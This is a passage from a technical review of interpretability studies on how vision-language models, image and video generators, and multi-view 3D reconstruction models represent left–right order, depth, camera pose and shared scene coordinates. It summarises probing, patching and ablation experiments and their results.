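Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the image tokens of squares, taken straight after the projector, to classify each token as left, middle or right. After training on 90 images, the probes classified the tokens in 30 new images almost perfectly. When the squares were in a row, the probes also gave each square's label to the blank background above and below it, forming vertical strips. Squares in a column produced horizontal strips, and diagonal arrangements produced diagonal strips. The pattern persisted when the squares were placed on top of real photographs.

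To find out whether the language model uses this information, the researchers swapped image tokens between two images. For example, the first image might have a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the second the reverse. They replaced the first image's red-square tokens with the second image's, and did the same for the blue squares. Each location keeps its colour, but its tokens now come from the opposite side of an image.

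Swapping only the tokens of the squares in Qwen2-VL-7B usually left the answer the same. Swapping the squares together with their strips changed the answer from red to blue, whether the swap was made right after the projector or at any layer of the language model up to layer 24. The language model apparently can't locate an object from the object's own tokens alone.

It is less clear how much the background contributes. In Qwen2-VL-7B, two squares cover 8 of the 144 tokens, while two strips 4 tokens wide cover 96 if they run the full height of the image. Swapping the strips also swaps the squares, so it doesn't show that the background alone could change the answer. Attention in the vision encoder may also spread traces of each square's colour into the nearby background. After a swap of the squares alone, those traces would still match the original arrangement. Probing the background tokens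 for colour would test this.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with the key-swapping experiment by Assouel and colleagues, who misled the same model by changing only the objects' own tokens. Their question identified an object by its shape and asked for its colour, so the model did not have to compare two places first. The background may matter more for working out which place the question means than for retrieving the colour once the place is known, but that would not explain why swapping the squares alone in the late layers did not work reliably.

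### Where the order comes from when the encoder doesn't supply it

Cui and colleagues also tried to remove the order from the image tokens. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. The table shows accuracy before and after these replacements. Chance is 33%.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
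|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Most of the models did much worse but stayed above chance. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of the language model now changed the answer. The language model can therefore work out an order itself and attach it to the objects' tokens. Cui and colleagues describe the vision encoder as the main source of order and the language model as a backup.

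The drop in accuracy may overstate how much the models rely on the encoder. Every replacement square came from the middle of an image, so its tokens probably encoded the wrong position rather than no position. That might also explain why Qwen2-VL-2B fell below chance on pictures of objects.

Models differ in whether the vision encoder or the language model constructs the order. In Pixtral, swapping the strips changed answers only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers where swapping the squares worked after the removal. Pixtral's language model therefore seems to construct the order, which may be why Pixtral's accuracy was low to begin with. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the strips right after the projector had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 on changed answers. The order still comes from the vision encoder, because Qwen3-VL also feeds features from the middle of the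 encoder directly into the first layers of the language model.

### Scene layout or position codes

The strips could mean that background tokens record how the objects around them are arranged, or only that each token records its own column. A probe trained on squares in three fixed places can succeed by learning three ranges of columns. It would then give every token in a range the same label, including tokens from blank background.

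An appendix by Cui and colleagues gives strong evidence on this question. Gemma's vision encoder adds a learned position code to each patch at the input. Before any attention, a probe trained on the squares assigned a probability of 0.90 to a square's label on background tokens in the same column, and 0.20 elsewhere. No token had yet received information from any other, so these strips can't contain information about the objects. Qwen2-VL's encoder adds position only through attention. In that encoder, the first probe was at chance and the strips formed over the first five to ten layers. Cui and colleagues say these results are consistent with the strips being a by-product of how the encoder represents position, which seems right.

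The squares' own tokens contain some information about the arrangement. The researchers tested this with two rows of squares, one shifted left and the other right, so that the last square of one row was in the same place as the first square of the other. A probe using only position would have to give these two squares the same label, so it could label at most five of the six squares correctly (83%). At the input of Gemma's encoder, probe accuracy was 81%, about what position alone allows. By layer 10, it was over 99% in both Gemma and Qwen2-VL-7B, so by then a square's token also indicated whether it was first or last in its row.

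Information about fixed coordinates and information about relative order exist side by side. When the researchers trained a probe on one row and tested it on the other, accuracy was 10% or lower in Gemma and no more than 60% in Qwen2-VL, so the probe had relied largely on fixed coordinates. Swapping strips between shifted rows gave substantial probability to both the answer expected from coordinates and the one expected from order. When they repeated the swap on the order information that the language model itself had computed, the answers followed relative order almost exclusively.

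In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each image patch the position code of its mirror-image column but left the pixels unchanged. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 93.2% of the answers to left–right questions then matched the answers the model gives for a mirrored image, compared with 8.6% of its original answers. The figures were 89.6% and 6.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B, and 84.3% and 19.8% for InternVL3-2B.

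Mirroring the position codes in the language model instead changed at most 2.5% of the left–right answers that each of these models had given correctly for both versions of the image. This is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL because the edit hardly affects the language model's calculations. The edit is much larger in InternVL3-2B but still had little effect.

When a question has only two possible answers, any disturbance of the codes will reverse some answers, so Enhao Cui and colleagues also shuffled the columns at random. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed more answers than shuffles that preserved it, by 19 to 31 percentage points, though the order-preserving shuffles also changed many. On questions with four options (left, right, on and under), mirroring the codes turned 72% to 95% of the left–right answers into their opposites.

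The position codes are therefore part of how these models represent a scene, even if a strip of background contains no information about the scene's objects. If an object's tokens combine its features with its position, the language model has enough information to recover the layout from a set of well-described places, like those that could explain the results of Huang and colleagues. The model doesn't need to compare two places until a question requires it.

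### Strengthening the order signal on photographs

Kelly Cui and colleagues tested whether their findings hold for ordinary photographs from COCO, with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They multiplied the probes' direction vectors by a strength between 1 and 15 and added them to every image token. A model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

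| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the change | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Errors corrected, best strength for each question | 54.5% | 40.2% |
| Same, with random directions | 13.1% | 9.6% |
| Errors corrected, one strength for all questions | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Accuracy on all questions at strength 6 | 70.9% | 53.6% |

The highest figure, 54.5%, comes from choosing whichever strength worked for each question, which requires knowing the answer. The last row also accounts for correct answers that the change made wrong. Gemma lost 18.5% of its correct answers, so its net gain was less than one point, while Qwen2-VL-2B lost 6.4% and had a net gain of almost 11 points.

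The advantage over random directions shows that these directions matter for spatial questions, but it is less clear why. Every token receives the same addition, so the addition can't indicate which object is on the left. Presumably it affects how the language model uses position information that the tokens already contain. In Qwen2-VL-2B, directions from a left–right probe corrected 33% of the errors on above–below questions, nearly as many as directions from an above–below probe (35%). Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that both axes share an order code, but a general increase in sensitivity to position could produce the same result.

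### Location codes attached to words

The word for an object in the question is a third place where the model may represent the object's location. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped activations between a photograph and its mirror image while a model answered a left–right question. Swapping them at the image tokens reversed the answer in early layers but not in later ones. Swapping them at the text tokens had a growing effect from the middle layers on. Swapping them at just the words for the two objects had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers.

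To isolate the location code, Kang and colleagues placed each object in turn in the 16 cells of a 4-by-4 grid and recorded the vector of its word, $\phi(o; i, j)$, for each cell. They then subtracted the word's average vector $\bar\phi(o)$ over all the cells and averaged the result over N objects:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi(o; i, j) - \bar\phi(o)\right]$$

The subtraction removes the word's meaning and leaves a part that depends on the object's location. Adding these codes to the words for objects in COCO photographs, to move the objects to the opposite side, reversed a median of about 64% of answers across 11 models. Noise vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%, so part of the effect comes from disruption alone.

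These codes probably begin in the vision encoder. If attention copies an object's image token into the object's word, it copies the position code too. Kang and colleagues found that a simple linear map from position codes to word codes accounts for about 85% of the variation. This result fits well with the experiments that mirrored the encoder's codes.

Studies seem to disagree about which tokens the answer depends on, partly because they used different questions. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared several kinds of question in Qwen3-VL-4B. They kept the image tokens and replaced the text tokens in every layer with those from a run on another image. Answers about how two objects were arranged followed the text tokens for 98% of generated images and 91% of photographs. Answers that named an object followed the image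 tokens for 100% of generated images and 97% of photographs. Answers about the position of a single object followed the image tokens in simple generated images but mostly followed the text tokens in photographs.

Kang and colleagues asked for a relation, while Kelly Cui and colleagues asked for a colour, which the last token can read directly from the image. But Cui and colleagues' question also involved a relation, since the model had to find the square to the left of the green one. In one route that fits most of the evidence, the words for objects get positions from the image tokens, the last token uses those positions to work out a place, and the model then returns to the image tokens for the colour there. Assouel and colleagues found parts of this route in a single model, where caption words received position information in layers 5 to 15, before the position heads used it.

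Salazar and colleagues also show why experiments that remove a route can mislead. When they blocked the last token from attending to the image, the model named objects almost as well by using the text tokens instead, although the patching had shown that it normally uses the blocked route. Similarly, the order that a language model works out after losing the encoder's signal may matter little when the signal is present.

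Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, traced how LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral answer questions about relative position. They ran each model on pairs of images in which two objects had swapped places, and copied activations from one run to the other. The copied activations changed the answer when they came from image tokens in early to middle layers, from the words for the objects in middle layers, and from the last token in late layers. Changing the image tokens also changed the locations encoded in the object words, which directly links the first two stages.

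Their results show that the location information that matters in LLaVA, InternVL and Pixtral extends well beyond the strips. Copying all the image tokens almost always transferred the answer, copying the objects' strips worked less well, and copying only the tokens inside the objects' outlines worked least well. When Song and colleagues measured the effect in the other direction, averaged over all layers, changing every image token reversed 51% to 69% of answers. Changing only the objects and their strips reversed 34% in LLaVA, 12% in InternVL and 5% in Pixtral.

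The answer to a question about two objects' relative position depends on where they are and which one the question is about. "Is the cat left of the dog?" and "Is the dog left of the cat?" have opposite answers for the same image. Song and colleagues found a direction in the vectors of the object words that distinguishes the object being asked about from the one it is compared with. Pushing the vectors the wrong way along this direction made correct answers less likely. The image tokens come before the question, so they can't encode which object is being asked about.

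The text tokens might still hold a copy of the scene. In another test by Salazar and colleagues, the model received random noise instead of the photograph, along with the text tokens from a run on the real photograph, and it answered 95% of questions about relations correctly. But those tokens came from a run with the same question, so they may have contained only what that question required. A better test of whether text tokens store a scene would be to keep the image information from one question and use it to answer a different one.

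The location codes also seem to describe places in the picture more than places in the room. When Kang and colleagues changed an object's height code in LLaVA-1.5, the model also changed its answers about whether the object was in front of or behind another. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Enhao Cui and colleagues found that mirroring the encoder's height codes changed 44% of answers about which of two objects was closer, while mirroring the width codes changed 20%. Objects higher in a photograph are often farther away, so a model can answer many questions about depth from height alone.

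## Depth and layout in models trained without 3D labels

A depth map gives the distance from the camera to the visible surface at every pixel, so it describes one view. If the camera moves 1 metre towards a lamp 3 metres away, the lamp's depth falls to 2 metres, but its distance from a nearby bed stays the same. A representation of the scene would also have to contain what doesn't change when the camera moves. Models trained only on images or video receive neither depths nor camera positions, so anything they represent about either must come from regularities in the pictures.

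### Depth inside an image generator

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for representations of depth in the first version of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from captions. The model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, using 15 steps in this study. The network works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels.

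An invented scene has no true depth, so the researchers used one existing model to estimate relative depth in the finished pictures and another to outline the most prominent object. They trained linear probes on the self-attention layers with 246 pictures and tested them on 371 others. The probes couldn't combine information from different grid positions.

The foreground score in the table is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas. For example, two 100-pixel regions that share 85 pixels have a score of 0.85. The depth score is the root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

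| Activations probed | Foreground | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Untrained network, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Image compressor, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image compressor, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Most of the result comes from training, and a linear probe can recover little about depth from the compressed image alone. At step 5, when a person can barely make out anything in the decoded picture, the probe already predicts the depth of the finished picture fairly well. The depth estimator that supplied the labels failed on the partly denoised pictures until step 11, but it was designed for clean photographs, so the comparison is a little unfair.

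Depth was harder to read from the convolutional layers. Their scores improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8, small enough for a 3-by-3 filter to cover much of the image. Yida Chen and colleagues suggest that working out depth requires context from the whole image, which attention supplies directly.

### Changing the picture through the probe

To test whether Stable Diffusion uses these signals, they shifted the outline of each foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction in 512-pixel-wide images. They then adjusted the activations until the frozen probe's output matched the shifted outline, and let generation continue with the same caption and starting noise. Editing only the first five steps was enough. Over 1,855 edits, the median Dice score between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture.

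They did the same with whole depth maps, editing the first three steps. The median error between the shifted map and the depth of the new picture was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original.

This is good evidence that the edited activations help determine where objects appear in the picture. It is weaker evidence about depth itself, because shifting a depth map changes both where objects are in the image and the distance at each pixel. In a few hand-made examples that test depth more directly, Yida Chen and colleagues inserted a second object into the depth signal and gradually increased its distance. The object in the picture moved back and sometimes went out of focus. In one example it also shrank, but they had scaled it down in the edited depth map too.

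### Good surfaces, poor matches

A model can represent depth well in every photograph without connecting two photographs of the same room, so El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested both abilities in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. To test the first, they trained probes to predict depth and surface orientation from a single image. These probes were small convolutional networks that combined features from several layers, so they could compute more themselves than a linear probe could.

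They tested the other ability, matching, without a probe. They took the features at a point in one image, found the most similar features in another image of the same object, and checked whether the two points lay close together on the real object. The table shows depth and orientation results for indoor photographs, and matching results for objects photographed in different surroundings. For each model, the matching figures come from the layer with the best average.

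| Model | Depth within 25% of the truth | Orientation error | Correct matches, views 0–30° apart | Correct matches, views 90–120° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Base | 93% | 22° | 91% | 32% |
| Supervised transformer | 87% | 29° | 92% | 22% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83% | 25° | 91% | 11% |
| Masked autoencoder | 68% | 30° | 77% | 11% |
| CLIP | 52% | 35° | 42% | 11% |

DINOv2 may have had some advantage on the indoor photographs, because its developers used that dataset, among others, to select its training images. But it also had the best depth scores on the separate object dataset. Learning from captions doesn't fully explain CLIP's poor results, since a convolutional version of CLIP reached 78% on depth.

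Matching inevitably gets somewhat worse for any model as views move further apart, because they share less visible surface. But Stable Diffusion went from among the best models at small angles to among the worst at large ones, and its errors on chairs suggest why. When two chairs were seen from similar angles, it matched their parts accurately. When the angles were very different, it confused one leg with another and one seat corner with another, but seldom a leg with a corner.

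Those errors would make sense if the features recorded roughly "chair leg, on the right of the picture", because a different leg fits that description from the other side of the chair. A model that located parts relative to the chair would avoid these errors, since the front left leg stays the front left leg wherever the camera is. El Banani and colleagues conclude that the representations are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". The models seem to describe the visible surface from one viewpoint, including its distance and slope, without placing it in a scene that stays the same between views.

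Newer models still have the problem. Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, show that DINOv2's matches drift away from the correct point as the camera moves around a scene. On indoor scenes, the average matching error, as a normalised distance in the image, was 0.103 for both a small DINOv2 model and DINOv3-Base, 0.151 for CLIP, and 0.185 for SAM, a segmentation model. *PoseBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well features capture an object's pose, reports that performance falls by 20% to 40% in relative terms when the test moves to real-world images, but that known object geometry can correct many of the errors. It recommends layers about 45% to 70% of the way up DINOv2 and DINOv3 over the last layer.

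The information may still be present despite the drift. Segre and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on pairs of matching points, and the error fell from 0.103 to 0.035 while the model still processed each image separately. Letting the images exchange information through attention lowered the error only a little further, to 0.026. Single images therefore seem to supply most of the information needed for matching in these scenes, but DINOv2's original training doesn't arrange the features for matching.

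### Why matching is an imperfect test

The two abilities that El Banani and colleagues tested partly conflict. A token that records its patch's distance from the camera has to change when the camera moves, which makes the tokens for the same point less similar across the two views.

Suppose the first two coordinates of a token identify a chair leg, and the third is +2 if the leg is near the camera and −2 if it is far. In the first view, leg A is near, so its token is (1, 0, 2). From the opposite side, leg A is far and leg B is near, so their tokens are (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, 2). The first token's cosine similarity is −0.6 with the correct leg and 0.8 with the wrong one. Matching by cosine similarity therefore picks the wrong leg, even though every token records the correct leg and depth. A readout that ignored the third coordinate would match leg A correctly.

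In practice, a model can produce accurate 3D output even when its encoder's features match poorly. Segre and colleagues also tested VGGT, a model trained to reconstruct 3D scenes. On the indoor scenes, its encoder's features matched slightly worse than DINOv2's (0.114), but the complete model, with its decoder and a point tracker, did much better (0.033). The encoder's features matched better than DINOv2's on a more varied set of scenes, so the failure isn't general.

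A model can also be good at matching without representing the scene. A sticker on a suitcase may be so distinctive that the model recognises it from any angle without representing where the suitcase or the camera is.

### What video models add

Video shows the same scene from changing positions, so a model trained on it might learn more about layout. Zixuan Huang, Li and colleagues tested this in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), using a small transformer with four blocks as a probe. The probe takes the features of four frames, and in each block, tokens exchange information within their own frame, then across all four frames.

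The probe uses this to predict the depth of each frame, the position of each camera relative to the first, and a pointmap, which assigns a 3D point to every pixel in coordinates fixed to the first camera. A table leg should get the same coordinates in all four frames, so the pointmap tests for a layout that stays fixed as the camera moves. The training targets are very good estimates rather than measurements, because they came from running VGGT on all the frames of each video.

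The table orders the models by their pointmap error on videos of whole scenes. The camera score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Pointmap error, objects | Pointmap error, scenes | Depth error, scenes | Camera score, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (video generator) | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Fast3R (trained on 3D data) | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |
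| Aether (CogVideoX with 3D fine-tuning) | 0.501 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| V-JEPA (predicts hidden parts of videos) | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX (video generator) | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| DINOv2 (single images) | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |

WAN2.1-14B did better than Fast3R on scenes, although it had never trained on 3D data. Fast3R did slightly better on objects, where the test videos came from a dataset it had trained on. DINOv2 had a lower depth error on scenes than V-JEPA, CogVideoX and Aether, but by far the highest pointmap error. El Banani and colleagues found the same pattern, with good information about each visible surface and little about how the views fit together.

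Larger models weren't always better. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters cut WAN's pointmap error by 23%, but going from 2 to 5 billion raised CogVideoX's by 2%. The larger WAN model was also trained on additional high-quality data, which may have contributed more to the improvement than its size did. In all the video generators, the best features came from the middle layers, with only a modest amount of noise added to the video.

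Zixuan Huang and colleagues then compared the probe's error with how well features matched across frames. Among the video generators, better matching went with lower error. DINOv2 and V-JEPA did not fit this pattern. Both matched points across views very well, DINOv2 even better than V-JEPA, yet the probe did much worse with either of them than with WAN2.1-14B. V-JEPA ranked in the middle on probe error, so the contrast is much sharper for DINOv2.

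DINOv2 can therefore match better than most models and still drift, and we can learn little about its global 3D structure from either result. Zixuan Huang and colleagues suggest that video features match less well because they also record local motion, which changes from frame to frame at the same point on an object. The noise added in the generators probably also makes matching harder.

### When the probe does the combining

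DINOv2 processed each frame separately in this experiment, so none of its tokens could contain information from another frame. The probe must have put the points into common coordinates. Its moderate success on objects shows that a four-block transformer can do a fair amount of 3D reconstruction from features computed separately for each image. So we can't assume that the other models' pointmap scores measure a scene those models had already assembled.

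The gap between DINOv2 and the video models is more informative, because the probe was the same. But the video models processed more of each clip than the four frames given to the probe, so part of their advantage may come from views that the DINOv2 probe never received. Halving the width of the probe raised WAN's pointmap error on scenes from 1.051 to 1.317 but did not change the order of the four models tested. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one probe size, although the smaller probe could still compare frames.

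Segre and colleagues used a similar probe to predict the orientation of surfaces in coordinates shared by several views. With the small DINOv2 model, 16% of predictions were within 11.25° of the truth. On the same collection of objects, El Banani and colleagues had reached 48% with a probe on DINOv2-Base that used each camera's own coordinates. The models and probes differ, but the gap suggests that DINOv2 lacks a common frame more than it lacks information about surfaces. When Segre and colleagues added attention between views to DINOv2, their figure rose to 25%. Their probe also has attention across views and could do some of the alignment itself, so their claim that it only reads out structure already in the features is too strong.

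One way around this is to prevent the probe from comparing patches across views. Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, tried to recover how the camera had moved between two images of a static room:

$$\Delta P \approx W\left(\varphi(z_2) - \varphi(z_1)\right)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the features of the two images, φ is a small network that processes each image alone, and W is a linear map. ΔP has six numbers, three for the camera's shift and three for its rotation. The probe combines the two views only by subtraction, so it cannot search one image for a patch from the other.

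For DINOv2, this explained about 65% of the variance in camera motion, averaged over three rooms. Without φ, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average motion, and raw pixels failed even with φ. DINOv2's features therefore contain information about camera position, but not in a form that simple subtraction can recover.

The 65% somewhat overstates how well the method works. Across 707 rooms, the predictions for DINOv2 beat guessing the average in only 31%, and they explained more than 30% of the variance in only 3%. A network trained on a particular room could also learn what that room looks like from different places. Caroline Chen and colleagues therefore trained φ on up to 200 rooms and tested it on 31 new ones. The share of new rooms where it beat guessing the average rose from about 18% with 5 training rooms to 50% with 200, and was still rising. The researchers could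 not predict the camera's absolute position at all, and they conclude that DINOv2 encodes relations between views rather than locations in a particular scene.

### Viewing direction, and what an edit can reach

A probe can also succeed by measuring a few things in the image, such as the size of an object or the angle of its shadow. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested for this with rendered scenes of a red sphere and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved, its aim and zoom changed to keep the spheres' centres at the same two pixels. A linear readout of the features at the two spheres had to predict the direction from which the camera viewed the pair.

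At camera positions like those in training, the readout from DINOv2 was off by 2.6° on average. A small network given only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did about as well, at 2.4°. At positions well outside the training range, DINOv2's error rose only to 6.8°, while the network's rose to 63°, compared with the 90° expected by chance. Seven of the eight models Ding tested, including CLIP and a masked autoencoder, stayed below 9°.

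The features thus contain more about viewing direction than those measurements do. But the result depends on simple scenes. With scanned household objects, the models no longer represented direction the same way for every pair of objects, and the readouts of two image generators failed completely outside the training range.

Ding also edited the direction signal in one of these generators, PixArt-α. Removing the signal at one layer raised the error of a readout at the next layer from 7° to 37°, so later layers depend on it for information about direction. But when Ding set the signal to a direction 90° or 180° away during generation, the view in the finished picture turned by at most 7°. The edit instead changed the material of the spheres, their shadows and the texture of the floor.

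Yida Chen and colleagues had moved objects by editing the whole grid of activations in Stable Diffusion, whereas Ding changed only the tokens on the two spheres. A picture's viewpoint also shows in the perspective of the floor, the shadows and the background. Ding concludes that the evidence that sets the viewpoint is spread over all of these, where an edit to the objects alone cannot change it.

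## How multi-view models combine several images of one scene

A model that reconstructs a room from several photographs has to place them all in the same coordinates, which requires working out where each camera stood. Such models are therefore a fairly direct test of whether a network keeps shared geometry in one place. They also have little geometry built in. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) points out that VGGT, one of the best known, is a generic transformer without hand-coded geometric rules, so it has to learn any 3D structure from data.

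### One set of coordinates for every photograph

DUSt3R, the model that started this line of work, takes two photographs and produces a pointmap for each, both in the coordinates of the first camera. The same encoder processes each image separately. Two decoders, one per image, then update the patch tokens in a series of blocks. Each block applies self-attention within the image, then cross-attention to the other image, then an MLP. A final readout turns the patch tokens into 3D points. For more than two photographs, a separate procedure aligns the results from all the pairs.

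For the first photograph, the network needs only the depth at each pixel and the properties of the lens. For the other one, it also needs the relative pose, which is the rotation R and shift t that convert the first camera's coordinates into the second's. Let r be the direction from the second camera through a pixel, scaled to a depth of 1, and let d be the depth there. The point's position in the first camera's coordinates is

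$$X = R^{-1}(d\,r - t)$$

Depth and direction vary from pixel to pixel, but the camera's rotation R and translation t are the same for the whole image. A network could compute R and t once and store them in one token accessible to every patch, but DUSt3R has no token set aside for this.

VGGT accepts any number of images and encodes each one with DINOv2-Large. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (Wang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model then adds a camera token and four register tokens to each image. These tokens start from one set of learned values in the first image and another in all the rest, which marks the first image as the one whose coordinates the model should use. In each of 24 layers, attention within single images alternates with global attention across the tokens of all images.

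At the end, VGGT discards the registers. According to *OmniVGGT* (2025), the camera tokens pass through four more self-attention layers and a linear layer, which predict each camera's position, orientation and lens. *Diversity-aware View Partitioning for Scalable VGGT* (2026) describes this prediction as nine numbers per image. VGGT predicts depth maps and pointmaps from the patch tokens.

Depth Anything 3 also has camera tokens. It predicts a depth map and a ray map, which describes the line of sight through each pixel. The model passes information between images only from its middle layers on.

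### How patches move into place

Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding multi-view transformers*, trained separate probes on the residual stream of a DUSt3R model after every self-attention, cross-attention and MLP step in the decoders. Each probe was a five-layer network that received a single patch token and predicted the 3D points for that patch. Unlike the probes that Zixuan Huang and colleagues used on video models, which could compare frames, these probes couldn't compare patches. If a probe predicted a patch's position correctly, the patch's own token must have contained that position in the shared coordinates.

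The encoder's output already contained a good estimate of the first photograph's geometry. The estimated positions of the second photograph's patches started out wrong and changed during the decoder blocks. For two similar views of a fire hydrant, the rotation was correct after one block, and later blocks adjusted the scale and shift. For chairs photographed from nearly opposite sides, the correct pose emerged only after several blocks. The model never found the correct pose for a tree stump photographed from opposite sides.

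Cross-attention and self-attention did different jobs. Cross-attention moved patches that showed something visible in both photographs towards their matches in the first. Self-attention then brought the remaining patches along. Suppose the second camera stands 4 metres to the right of the first and sees points A, B and C along a wall, while the first camera sees only A and B. The positions, in metres, could change like this:

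| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decoder | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After cross-attention | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| After self-attention | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Cross-attention puts A and B in the right place but distorts the wall, because C should be 1 metre to the right of B and no longer is. Self-attention can correct this using the distances between the points, without any token having to contain the number 4.

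To measure shape separately from pose, Stary and colleagues rotated and shifted the second photograph's predicted points as a rigid whole to fit the true points as closely as possible, then measured the remaining error. On 1,000 pairs of images from rendered indoor scans, the self-attention layers reduced this error by 94% of its value at the start of the decoder, while cross-attention raised it by 11% and the MLPs by 7%. Cross-attention isn't making the reconstruction worse, because it also improves the pose, which this measure ignores.

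The matches also improved. In the first cross-attention layer, 5 of 12 heads attended to likely matches. On the chairs, early heads matched an armrest with any armrest, while later heads found the correct one. Stable Diffusion's features similarly confused one chair leg with another. The share of matches correct to within 16 pixels, the width of a patch, rose from 40% at the start of the decoder to over 60% after six blocks. Stary and colleagues measured this using the best head in each layer, so a typical head would do worse.

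### Blocking the tokens that could hold a pose

Self-attention could also repair the wall by reading "4 metres" from a central store, and the probe results alone don't rule this out. Stary and colleagues looked for such a store in the second decoder block, which did the most to restore shape. Four of its 12 self-attention heads attended to the same few patches almost regardless of which patch was receiving the information. These patches are probably high-norm tokens like those in DINOv2, and a pose stored in them could reach the whole image.

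When the researchers blocked the five tokens that received the most attention in those four heads, the pointmap hardly changed and the relative pose remained correct. They concluded that self-attention doesn't depend on a global pose.

This test covered only one pair of images, one block, four heads and five tokens, and the evidence is a picture of the probed pointmap rather than a measured error in the model's final output. For that pair, the hydrant, the rotation was already right before the second block, so a pose store could have had its effect by then. The other eight heads might also have carried the information. Blocking the tokens in every block, on difficult pairs such as the chairs, would be much more informative.

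### What two cameras imply about each other's images

Researchers can test a model for pose without having it predict 3D points. If a photograph shows the tip of a lamp, the tip lies somewhere along the line of sight through its pixel, but the photograph doesn't determine how far away. In an image from another camera, that line of sight appears as a line, and the tip must lie on it. The rules that connect points in one image to lines in the other are called epipolar geometry.

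A 3-by-3 matrix F, the fundamental matrix, expresses all of these rules at once. Write a pixel with coordinates u and v as x = (u, v, 1). If $x_1$ and $x_2$ show the same point in the two images, then

$$x_2^\top F x_1 = 0, \qquad F = K_2^{-\top}[t]_\times R\,K_1^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ describe the lenses and $[t]_\times$ is the matrix that computes the cross product with t. For two cameras side by side that face the same way, with R and both K matrices equal to the identity and t = (1, 0, 0), the equation reduces to $v_1 - v_2 = 0$. A point must then be at the same height in both images.

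The fundamental matrix F depends only on the cameras, not on the lamp. It has nine entries, but its overall scale makes no difference and its determinant must be zero, which leaves seven independent numbers.

In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer probes to predict the fundamental matrix F at each layer of DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. They measured error as roughly the distance in pixels between true matches and the positions F allows. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, they probed the camera tokens. The error dropped sharply around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling until the last layer. Linear probes showed the same trend with larger errors.

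Success in the last layer is expected, because VGGT is trained to predict the camera parameters from the camera tokens, and F can be computed from those parameters with the formula above. More interestingly, the information appears quite suddenly, halfway through the network.

DUSt3R has no camera token, so Bratulić and colleagues averaged its features after each decoder block. They could recover F from the early blocks onward, with slightly larger errors near the end. Averaging removes the link between individual patches and their matches, so some pose information must survive without it. But you can't tell from an average whether that information came from many patches or a few.

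### Disabling the heads that match patches

Bratulić and colleagues next looked for attention heads that find matches. For each patch in one image, they checked whether the patch with the highest attention in the other image showed the same point. In VGGT, many heads did this well from about layer 10 to layer 16, starting just before F became easy to recover. DUSt3R had such heads from its first decoder block, where F was already recoverable. VGGT's earliest layers tended to match any chair leg with any other, and DUSt3R's earliest layers did the same with armrests.

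The researchers then disabled the best matching heads and calculated F from the cameras that each model predicted. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the errors became so large that they call the result complete failure. Disabling just four heads in one VGGT layer did substantial damage. Disabling heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. In DUSt3R, the early layers mattered most, and the broadest interventions left it without a valid camera pose in 72% of cases.

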